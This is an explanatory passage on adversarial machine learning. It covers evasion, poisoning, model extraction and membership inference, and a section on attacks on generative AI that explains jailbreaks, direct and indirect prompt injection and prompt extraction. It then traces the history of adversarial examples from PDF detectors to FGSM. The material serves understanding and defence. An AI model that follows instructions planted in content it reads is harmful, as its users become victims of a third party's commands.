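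A sponge attack uses inputs that make a model consume much more time or energy than usual. The answers may all be correct, but other users have to wait. Sponge poisoning alters the training data so that the resulting model is slow or uses more energy.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying it. If the spam filter in the stock-tip example returned its total score, an attacker could send seven emails of one word each and learn all seven weights from the scores. Extraction from a DNN is much harder. Jagielski and colleagues showed that recovering the exact model is impossible in general, and that even building one that behaves identically is NP-hard. An approximate copy may be enough, because the attacker can compute gradients on it and try the resulting adversarial examples on the original.

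Model inversion produces a typical example of a class, such as a face resembling those in the training data, though it can't directly recover the training images. Membership inference tries to determine only whether a particular record was in the training set. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was one of them. In a simple version, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set whenever its loss is below the average for training examples. A correct guess can do harm by itself, for instance by revealing a person's diagnosis if the training data came from patients with one rare disease.

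Differential privacy limits what membership inference can achieve. Its basic form guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy parameter unrelated to the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. Small values reduce accuracy, so organizations often choose larger ones. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million. A guarantee that weak is of little use for estimating actual leakage, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend that engineers also attack their own systems to measure it. Differential privacy protects the training data but does not prevent model extraction.

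The remaining cell of the grid combines poisoning with a privacy attack. An attacker may want to know what share of a training set has some sensitive attribute. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that she can estimate that share more accurately if she first adds suitable examples to the training data.

### Predictive and generative AI

Most of these attacks target models that choose a label or predict a number. Vassilev and colleagues call such systems predictive AI. They give a separate taxonomy for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Poisoning and model extraction appear in both taxonomies. For generative systems they add a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

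The newer classes differ mainly in who the attacker is and where her text enters the system:

- **Direct prompting attack.** The attacker is the system's main user and types the harmful input herself.
- **Jailbreak.** This is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output.
- **Direct prompt injection.** The user's text overrides instructions that have a higher level of trust, such as those from the application's developer.
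- **Indirect prompt injection.** A third party puts instructions into material that the system will read, such as a web page or document. The person using the system is often the victim.
- **Prompt extraction.** The attacker obtains the developer's hidden instructions.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. When an assistant summarizes a web page, the page should count only as data, but the model may treat a sentence in it as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

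Indirect prompt injection also requires a capability called resource control, which the predictive taxonomy lacks. The attacker needs only to edit something that the system will later retrieve, without touching the training data, the model or the user's request. If the system can send messages or run programs, her instructions may cause it to take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers.

Spam filtering and prompt injection are similar enough to belong to one field because in both, an opponent chooses the text that a trained model will process. But a successful attack is harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. An image has a correct label, while a request to a chatbot has many acceptable answers, and people disagree about which requests it should refuse. Biggio describes the older research as toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, and says that in research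 on language models the attacks are more realistic but security is ill-defined. Rando and colleagues made a related argument in 2025.

### Where the field ends

Generative adversarial networks have only the word "adversarial" in common with adversarial machine learning. One network generates images, and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The same engineer trains the two against each other so that both improve, and nobody is trying to harm the system. A trained generative adversarial network can still be attacked like any other model, and researchers have inferred private properties of the training data from such networks.

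Natural distribution shift is a change in the data that nobody makes to fool the model, such as the first snow in a camera's images. Tekeste and colleagues leave it out of scope because it has no adversary. The boundary is less clear in spam filtering, where new slang and spammers' new tricks appear in the same mail. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish cases by whether the attacker's procedure depends on the defender's model. If it doesn't, the attack amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and learn from them as with any other shift. Retraining is less reliable against an attacker who studies the new model and changes her inputs again.

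Using machine learning as a security tool is a different subject from adversarial machine learning, though the same product can involve both. Biggio describes a web firewall whose hand-written rules caught about 60% of SQL injection attacks. Adding machine learning raised that to more than 95%, which is an example of machine learning for security. His colleagues then tested attacks designed to evade the learned model. Training the model to withstand them raised its robustness from 40% to more than 90%, and that work is adversarial machine learning.

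The field, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, also excludes ordinary inaccuracy and conventional attacks on the computers that run a model. It therefore covers reconstructing a model's weights from its outputs, but stealing them by breaking into a server falls under computer security. Gilmer and colleagues point out that evasion isn't limited to learned models. Someone can design an input to fool a hand-written rule or use camouflage to fool a person.

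### Whether small changes describe real attackers

By 2018 most research on defenses used the same threat model, in which the attacker received a random input, usually an image, and could change it only within a small perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues found this model in well over fifty papers, many of them presented as contributions to security. They then looked for situations in which a real attacker would face these restrictions.

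| What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| An altered copy that people can't tell from the original | None found |
| An altered copy with the same content | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary | A disguise worn past both guards and a face recognition camera |
| Anything that delivers the required content | Spam or working malware |
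| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Someone pirating a boxing match has no reason to keep changes to the video invisible, because viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a thick border. Stop signs, a common example in papers on defenses, are also a poor fit for a threat model that requires invisible changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Engineers already have to design cars that cope with missing signs, because the wind blows signs over too.

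A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values and so counts as a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. The budget therefore excludes some changes that an attacker could make and people would be unlikely to notice.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. This can work better against a defended model than an ordinary one. Given the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks on unmodified images, an attacker satisfied with any error would need about 8 tries on average against the defended network and about 21 against the ordinary one.

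They then tested a defended classifier of handwritten digits, also by Mądry and colleagues, that had survived many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget. They altered only background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read the digit. The classifier misclassified every altered image. In another attack, which didn't use the model's weights, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. The classifier's robustness within the budget showed very little about its robustness to changes that leave the digit readable.

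### The case for a toy problem

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument, and the paper records his objection to treating a random test set as representative of real use. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Small-norm attacks produce such errors, even if the inputs involved are a tiny share of all possible images.

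He suggested choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If that share is p, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

The same two networks have clean accuracies of 95.2% (ordinary) and 87.3% (defended), and the defended one has a measured robust accuracy of 45.8%. If the ordinary one gets nothing right under attack, the defended one is better only when p is above about 15%. The true threshold may be higher, since 45.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy. For a different defense, the paper gives a break-even share of 7.1%. Either would be a high share of attacked inputs for a photo album and a low one for a spam filter.

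Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended small-norm examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The toy problem also works as a minimum test. An attacker who may make any change that preserves an image's content may make a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes also fails against this attacker. Showing this doesn't require settling how people perceive images.

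Success on the toy problem doesn't imply robustness to other attacks, as the digit experiment showed. Gilmer and colleagues add that the best solutions to the toy problem optimize its metric directly and seem not to help under other threat models. The original hope had therefore largely failed by 2018, but the toy problem remained a valid minimum test for attackers who can set the input numbers precisely and find the harmful change. Failure on it is weaker evidence when an attacker can only put an object in front of a camera, because the camera may not preserve a change of a few steps per pixel.

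### Evidence from deployed systems

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reported on deployed systems with millions of users, which they had examined with full access at Microsoft. They concluded that the most commonly studied adversarial examples were not a significant concern there, and that cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many vulnerabilities came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate wouldn't have removed them. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on the first try, which suggests that locking out anyone who submits several bad inputs can make a system much more secure. These findings come from one company, but few academic researchers have had comparable access.

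Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients. Their main case, as described by Vassilev and colleagues, was a commercial detector of phishing pages. Of 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 as adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimization. However, because the sample included only pages marked as uncertain, it would have excluded any page that the detector misclassified with high confidence.

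Companies may also have been unable to recognize more sophisticated attacks. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations in 2020 and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine learning systems, or to detect and respond to attacks on them. The absence of recorded gradient attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if many companies had been looking for them.

The incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collected in 2025 fit Apruzzese's account. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, many by people fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. The attempts involved masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The documented poisoning cases involved systems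 that kept learning from public input, including the malware service VirusTotal and the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch in 2016.

Some researchers conclude that defenses against gradient attacks aren't worth their drawbacks in some applications. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this for network intrusion detection. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or freely query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so many changes computed from gradients would not correspond to possible traffic. The paper describes simple blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model, as a more practical threat.

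But hiding gradients does not always protect a system. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who evaded the email protection product Proofpoint by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real one. Biggio and colleagues developed an attack on Windows malware detectors that uses no gradients. It adds sections of harmless programs to a malicious file, keeps the versions that score best, and repeats. The altered files also got past some commercial antivirus products, which surprised Biggio.

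*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses Apruzzese's objection. Its attack uses gradients to choose which positions in a file to change, then tests candidate changes and keeps the best one. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search but pick the candidates at random. If so, gradients mainly save effort, and a test that uses them can expose weaknesses that a patient attacker could find without them. How much effort they save depends on the system, and real criminals have often succeeded without gradients, using a mask or a blurred logo.

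## Why deep networks were assumed to be robust

By 2005 Lowd and Meek had shown how easily an attacker could evade a linear spam filter. Deep neural networks seemed likely to be more robust because they made few mistakes on test images, they coped with random noise, their nonlinear layers made it hard to tell which features mattered, and on some tasks their scores came to match those of people. These observations were mostly correct, but none of them shows that a deep network will withstand an attacker, because each concerns typical inputs or one kind of attack, and an attacker can look for exceptions.

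### Average error and adversarial risk

Average error is the probability that a classifier mislabels an input drawn at random from the data distribution:

E[1(f(x) ≠ y)].

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over random pairs of an input x and its label y. Adversarial risk is the probability that at least one change within the perturbation budget leads to a wrong label:

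E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y)].

Clean accuracy is one minus the average error, and robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk.

A test set gives a good estimate of average error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For 10,000 independent test images, it implies that the measured error will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error at least 95% of the time. This holds for any classifier, however complicated, as long as nobody used the test images to build it.

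Ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. Every ordinary mistake counts toward adversarial risk, because making no change to an image is within the budget. Testing gives no upper bound, because it runs the classifier on one image in each neighborhood, while adversarial risk depends on the worst case in the whole neighborhood. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of a single photograph. More test photographs wouldn't solve this problem. If someone could compute the worst case exactly for each of the 10,000 test images, the same test set would estimate adversarial risk as precisely as it estimates average error.

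In principle, a classifier can have an average error of zero and an adversarial risk of 100%. This happens if it labels every natural photograph correctly but, for each one, mislabels a slightly altered version that no camera would ever produce.

### High test accuracy and nearby points

The clearest statement of this expectation is in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that refuted it. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they would expect a network that generalizes well to be robust to small changes, since such changes can't turn a picture of one kind of object into a picture of another. They traced the idea to a 2009 argument by Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, that many nonlinear layers let a model generalize far from its training examples, for instance to the same object from a new viewpoint. They pointed out that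 such arguments assume the model already works very close to its training examples.

Machine learning researchers call this the smoothness assumption. In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio describes it as the most basic assumption in the field and present in most machine learning. Under this assumption, if two inputs x and y satisfy x ≈ y, then generally f(x) ≈ f(y). He worried that smoothness is too weak an assumption for learning complicated functions, but he didn't question whether trained networks satisfy it.

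The inference that a classifier is right everywhere near an input x has two premises: the correct label stays the same within a small distance of x, and the classifier is right at x. For images, the first is usually true, and testing supports the second. But the inference also needs a third premise, that the classifier's own answer stays the same near x. Training doesn't ensure this, because gradient descent lowers a loss that is ordinarily measured only at the training examples, not at the points around them. Many kernel methods, such as some support vector machines, build in smoothness by making predictions depend on similarities that fall off gradually with distance. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that this smoothness assumption does not hold for deep networks.

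The word "generally" in Bengio's formula also allows exceptions. A classifier can be right at nearly every point close to x and still be wrong at a few, and an attacker needs to find only one of those few.

Some deep learning researchers explicitly trained networks to be smoother. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) added a penalty to the training objective that made a network's internal representation less sensitive to small changes around the training examples. The penalty was meant to produce more useful features, and it would have had little purpose if ordinary training already made networks as insensitive as the researchers wanted.

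### Random noise and worst-case changes

Testing a classifier with random noise seems to fill the gap, since the noise produces points near x. Szegedy and colleagues noted that builders of the best image models already trained them on randomly deformed pictures to make them more robust. But the builders drew the deformations from the same distribution throughout training, so the training data never included changes chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

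A linear classifier is enough to show what random testing misses. Suppose it has 10,000 features, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Someone changes each feature by 0.05, up or down, and each change moves the score up or down by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

If the directions are random, most of the movements cancel. The variances of independent movements add up, so the typical total is

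0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every feature with a negative weight and lowers every feature with a positive one. All the movements then go the same way, and the score falls by

0.0005 × 10,000 = 5.

The two changes have the same size in both common norms, 0.05 in L∞ and 5 in L2, but the aligned change has a hundred times the effect of the random one. If the score was 1 above the threshold, the aligned change would easily reverse the decision, while the chance that random signs would do so is below 10⁻⁸⁶. A tester who tried a billion random changes on each of a million images would almost certainly find no failures.

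This gap grows with the number of features. With only 100 features and weights of ±0.1, the same change of 0.05 per feature would still move the score by about 0.05 if the signs were random, but by only 0.5 if they were aligned. Going from 100 features to 10,000 makes the worst case ten times as bad without changing the result of the noise test.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. In d dimensions, random noise typically has to be about √d times as long, in the L2 norm, as the smallest change that alters the label. An attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions, but can combine them optimally, needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one. The table applies these factors to the linear classifier with 10,000 features.

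| Kind of change | Typical change per feature needed to lower the score by 1 |
|---|---|
| Aligned with the weights | 0.01 |
| Best combination of 100 random directions | about 0.1 |
| Random | about 1 |

If the features are pixel brightnesses, the random change in the last row is as large as the whole range from black to white. In the middle row, an attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, needs a tenth of the change that random noise requires.

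The theorem also covers nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. Fawzi and colleagues measured flatness by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. Their formula accurately predicted how well several DNNs tolerated noise. Passing a noise test therefore shows that a DNN is safe in most directions but not necessarily in all of them, because the decision boundary may be very close to the image in a direction that random sampling almost never finds.

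### Nonlinearity and hidden features

The belief that nonlinear classifiers resist attack has a better documented origin, and it came from security researchers who did test against an opponent. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a detector that classifies PDF files only by how their parts are arranged, without using their text or code. A PDF file is organized roughly as a tree, and each of the detector's 6,087 features records whether a particular path through the tree is present. Malicious files often contain paths that run JavaScript when the file opens, and often lack ordinary paths such as the one to the page count.

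Šrndić and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the detector completely but can only add features, since removing parts of a malicious file might break it. They first evaded a linear SVM by adding the features with the most negative weights, much as a spammer adds "campus". A decision tree, which classifies a file by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, was even easier to evade. The attacker follows the path that led to "malicious" and adds a feature that sends the file down a different branch.

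The attack on the linear SVM failed against an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a nonlinear classifier that compares each new file with stored training examples. Šrndić and Laskov then tried what they considered the most aggressive strategy available. They chose the benign file that the classifier was most confident about and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious files.

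| Classifier | Result of copying a benign file's features |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Detection accuracy fell to about 50% |
| RBF SVM | Missed files rose from 28 to 30 of 5,000 |

Šrndić and Laskov give the success rate against the RBF classifier as 0.025%, although two additional misses in 5,000 is 0.04%, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison. They had no rigorous explanation for the difference between the classifiers, but suggested that the features the RBF classifier uses are "hidden behind" a nonlinear transformation that is hard to invert. Because the same attack had succeeded half the time against the linear classifier, they concluded that the robustness must come from the nonlinearity. They also proposed that classifiers that are easy to explain are easy to evade, and vice versa.

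The experiment kept the attack fixed and changed the classifier, so it measured how well that attack works against each one. Copying benign features works well against a linear score because each feature contributes separately, and enough benign features outweigh the malicious ones. The RBF score instead depends on a file's distance from complete stored examples. A malicious file keeps its malicious features when benign ones are added, so it may still be far from every benign example, which probably explains why the copying failed. Biggio and Roli point out more generally that resisting an attack designed for something else does not show whether a classifier would resist a worst-case attack.

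The argument about inversion fails as well, because the attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation. She only has to know which small change to her file would lower its score, and the gradient gives her that. The RBF score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are the stored examples, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a benign one, the αᵢ are positive weights, γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and b is a constant. Its gradient is

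−2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

Moving against the gradient takes a file toward nearby benign examples and away from nearby malicious ones. A computer can calculate the gradient as easily as the score itself, and the layers of a DNN allow the same kind of calculation. Following the gradient may not lead to the best solution, because evading the RBF classifier is a nonconvex optimization problem, as Šrndić and Laskov said, but an attacker only needs a file that the classifier labels benign.

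Biggio and other colleagues carried out such a gradient attack later in 2013, and Šrndić and Laskov used it in 2014 to evade nonlinear PDF detectors. Šrndić and Laskov's original measurement is still valid evidence about attackers who only copy features from benign files.

### Human-level scores and human perception

A person who can recognize a truck still recognizes it after every pixel has changed slightly. Researchers expected the same of deep networks, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020). Because networks excelled at many tasks, people thought they would follow rules and abstractions similar to those humans use. "Common folklore" held that successive layers compress an image into an increasingly abstract description.

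Some evidence for that picture came from researchers who searched for the images that most strongly activated a single unit. These images had something recognizable in common, such as a particular pen stroke in handwritten digits. But Szegedy and colleagues found equally coherent groups of images for random mixtures of units, so finding such a group for a single unit is weak evidence that the unit stands for a human concept.

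A test score counts a classifier's correct answers but doesn't measure how it reached them. Two classifiers with the same score can also make different mistakes. If a person and a network each label 95% of a test set correctly, they may disagree on as much as 10% of it. Even if they agreed on the whole test set, they could still disagree on an image unlike any in it. The spam filter in the stock-tip example could agree with a human reader about nearly all ordinary mail, but adding the words "university" and "campus" to the spam changes the filter's verdict and not the reader's.

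Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy drew a similar conclusion in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They compared modern classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing facade with little behind it, because the classifiers work on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs that would almost never occur naturally. They added that people often treated this flaw as particular to deep networks, although linear classifiers have it too.

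### How widespread the belief was

Before 2014, few papers explicitly claimed that deep networks resist small changes to their input. The clearest claim comes from speech recognition, where Yu, Seltzer and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) that a network's internal representations become less sensitive to small input changes with each additional layer.

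Yu and colleagues supported this with a calculation. For a given input, each layer has a largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a small change. When that factor is below 1, every small change shrinks as it passes through the layer. They calculated a version of this factor for each layer over six hours of recorded telephone speech, and the average was below 1 in every layer. The maximum over the recordings was above 1. They considered values above 1 necessary because a network has to enlarge differences near the boundary between two classes to tell them apart.

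An attacker will look for exactly those inputs, so the maximum matters more than the average. Shrinking a change also protects the label only if the distance to the decision boundary shrinks less. Szegedy and colleagues later studied AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition, and calculated an upper limit on how much each of its eight layers could stretch a change to any input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 times, and their product is about 790,000. Sufficiently low limits would have ruled out adversarial examples, though limits this high don't prove that they exist.

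The other evidence is indirect or comes from later accounts. Biggio and Roli recall that around 2010 the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be more robust than linear ones "was also becoming popular", but their only example is the PDF detector, which was not a deep network. Biggio's 2025 lecture gave only the same example. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite no earlier work for the folklore they describe. The inference from human-level scores can't have been common in speech recognition before 2014, because in 2013 Yu and colleagues still described the gap between machines and people as large on most tasks.

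How Szegedy and colleagues made their discovery is better evidence than these recollections. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to find out what a network had learned, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network label it differently. They expected the search to produce visible changes to the object or its background. They would probably not have chosen this method if they had thought an imperceptible change would be enough.

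Few people explicitly stated that deep networks were robust. The assumption may have been too familiar to write down, or few people may have held it. The expectation behind that search and the general reliance on smoothness favor the first explanation. It is therefore fair to say that deep learning researchers assumed DNNs were robust to small changes to images. There is very little evidence from the time for the stronger claim that they widely believed DNNs were secure against attackers.

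### Reliability when nobody is attacking

Szegedy and colleagues thought their result appeared to contradict the networks' good performance on new data. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers take up no length on a line but occur in every interval. They admitted that they didn't know how often such examples occur. The linear classifier shows that good performance and adversarial examples can coexist, since a random change can practically never alter its decision even when an aligned change of the same size does.

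A low average error is therefore still good evidence of how well a network handles inputs that nobody has chosen to cause mistakes, and adversarial examples give no reason to doubt results such as those of Yu and colleagues. In their experiments, a network with seven hidden layers got 17.1% of the words in telephone conversations wrong. A conventional system got 23.6% wrong without adjusting for individual speakers, and 20.4% wrong with two kinds of adjustment. Correcting recordings for the length of each speaker's vocal tract reduced the conventional system's errors by 9% but the deep network's by only 2%, which suggests that the network had already learned to ignore most of that variation.

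A network that performs well on average can also do badly without an attacker if the data change. Yu and colleagues trained a voice search network on high-quality recordings. It got 27.5% of words wrong on similar recordings, but 53.5% on versions without the higher frequencies. After they converted part of the training data to the lower quality, the error rate fell to 29.3% on the low-quality recordings and rose only to 28.3% on the high-quality ones.

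## Experiments that contradicted the assumption

### Evading nonlinear PDF detectors

In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov suggested that a nonlinear transformation had protected their PDF detector. Later that year they joined Biggio and five other researchers in testing nonlinear classifiers with a stronger attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, consider a classifier that gives each file a score g(x) and accepts files with a score below zero. The attacker starts with a malicious file x₀ and looks for the altered file x with the lowest score, subject to

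d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

Here d measures how much she has changed the file, and d_max is the perturbation budget. She takes a small step against the gradient of the score. If the step takes her outside the allowed region, she returns to its edge, and she repeats this process until the score stops falling. She continues after the score drops below zero because the defender could otherwise catch the file by slightly adjusting the threshold.

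The first demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 gray pixels. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. They then altered a 3 by at most 5,000 brightness steps in total, or an average of about 6 of the 255 steps per pixel. The SVM classified the result as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. Because the classifier was linear, this example illustrates the method but is not evidence about neural networks.

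The main test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files. The detectors counted how often about 100 keywords occurred in a file. As in Šrndić and Laskov's test, the simulated attacker could only add features. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files and measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords.

The linear SVM missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. In most cases the attacker kept adding the same keyword, /Linearized, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. An SVM with an RBF kernel withstood more additions. Against neural networks with one hidden layer, the attack failed because the network's score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there gave the attacker no useful direction, so she stopped after a few steps, which made the networks seem much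 more robust than the SVMs.

Biggio and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a different quantity to minimize:

g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum covers n legitimate files xᵢ, k is a similarity that falls with distance, h sets how fast it falls, and λ is the weight of the new term. The term pulls the malicious file toward legitimate ones even where the score is flat. With it, the attack evaded the neural networks and some of the RBF classifiers much more often. Results from the first version alone would have supported Šrndić and Laskov's conclusion that nonlinearity provides security.

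Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no copy of the detector. She knew which features it used and what type of classifier it was, and she had 100 files of her own, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on. She submitted her files to the detector, trained a substitute on its outputs and attacked the substitute. When the attack left out the extra term, the resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it.

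These experiments removed the main evidence that nonlinear classifiers are safe. But they did not test whether a deep network can fail on an image that looks unchanged, because the networks were small and shallow and their inputs were keyword counts from PDF files, which people don't look at.

### Nearly invisible changes to photographs

Szegedy and colleagues answered that question in December 2013. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label:

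minimize ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimized a combination of two quantities instead:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is small when the network gives the image the label l, and c sets the penalty for changing the image. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its old label. If c is too low, the label changes but the image changes more than necessary. They searched for a value in between, using L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimization method, to solve the problem for each c they tried.

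The search succeeded on every image tried, for every network studied. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square change over an image's pixels averaged 0.0065 across 64 images, on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. In the published examples, which were picked at random, AlexNet labeled every altered photograph "ostrich".

They also measured how large a change was needed to make several MNIST classifiers misclassify every training image. The linear classifiers in the table differ in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

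| Classifier | Errors on unaltered test images | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The network with layers of 100 units made less than a quarter as many mistakes as the first linear classifier, but a slightly smaller change fooled it. The least accurate classifier in the table was the hardest to fool. High test accuracy therefore didn't imply that a classifier would also label the points near an image correctly, contrary to what the smoothness assumption suggested.

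The networks seemed robust to random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial change, made the network with layers of 100 units misclassify only 5% of the images. In another test, the noise was so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

### Transfer between networks trained on different data

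Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit accidents of one network's training. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, then trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, and B had larger layers. The researchers made adversarial examples for one network from test images and tested the other networks on them. They then repeated the test with each change to an image enlarged in the same direction.

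| Examples made for | Network tested | Errors, smallest change (about 0.06) | Errors, enlarged change (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same data, different design) | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C (different data, same design) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C (different data and design) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (different data, same design) | 8.2% | 27% |
| Random noise | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly to a network trained on different data, causing only two to four times as many errors as random noise. An example found this way lies barely on the wrong side of its own network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Pushing the image farther in the same direction raised the other network's error rate to between 22% and 43%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. The networks must therefore be vulnerable in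 some of the same directions, for reasons that researchers still dispute.

### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search was slow because it had to solve an optimization problem for each image. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced it with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method. The altered image is

x + ε·sign(∇L),

where L is the loss for the correct label and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one slope per pixel, and the attacker keeps only the sign of each slope. She then makes a pixel brighter by ε if its slope is positive and darker by ε if it is negative.

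Suppose an image has three pixels, with slopes of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.01, and ε is 0.1. The attacker changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. If the slopes stayed constant over that distance, the loss would rise by 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.01) = 0.071. No other change within the same L∞ limit would raise it more, because each pixel moves as far as the limit allows in the direction that increases the loss. The third pixel adds only 0.001, but a real image may have hundreds of thousands of such pixels.

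For a linear classifier this calculation is exact, and it gives the aligned change that was a hundred times as effective as random noise in the example with 10,000 features. A deep network's slopes vary from input to input, so the step only approximates the worst change. Goodfellow and his co-authors found that the approximation was usually good enough to cause a misclassification. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labeled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel had changed by about one brightness step.

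*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives these error rates for whole test sets. A maxout network is a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its wrong answer.

| Model and data | ε | Errors under attack | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
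| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The faster method makes larger changes to the image. A change of 0.25 per pixel is about 64 brightness steps, roughly four times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed on the same kind of images. A person can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. The CIFAR-10 value isn't directly comparable with a limit such as 8/255, because the researchers had rescaled the images to give their pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

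The deep networks made somewhat fewer errors than the linear classifiers but were more confident in the errors they made. A system that referred only its uncertain cases to a person would therefore have let most of these images through without review.

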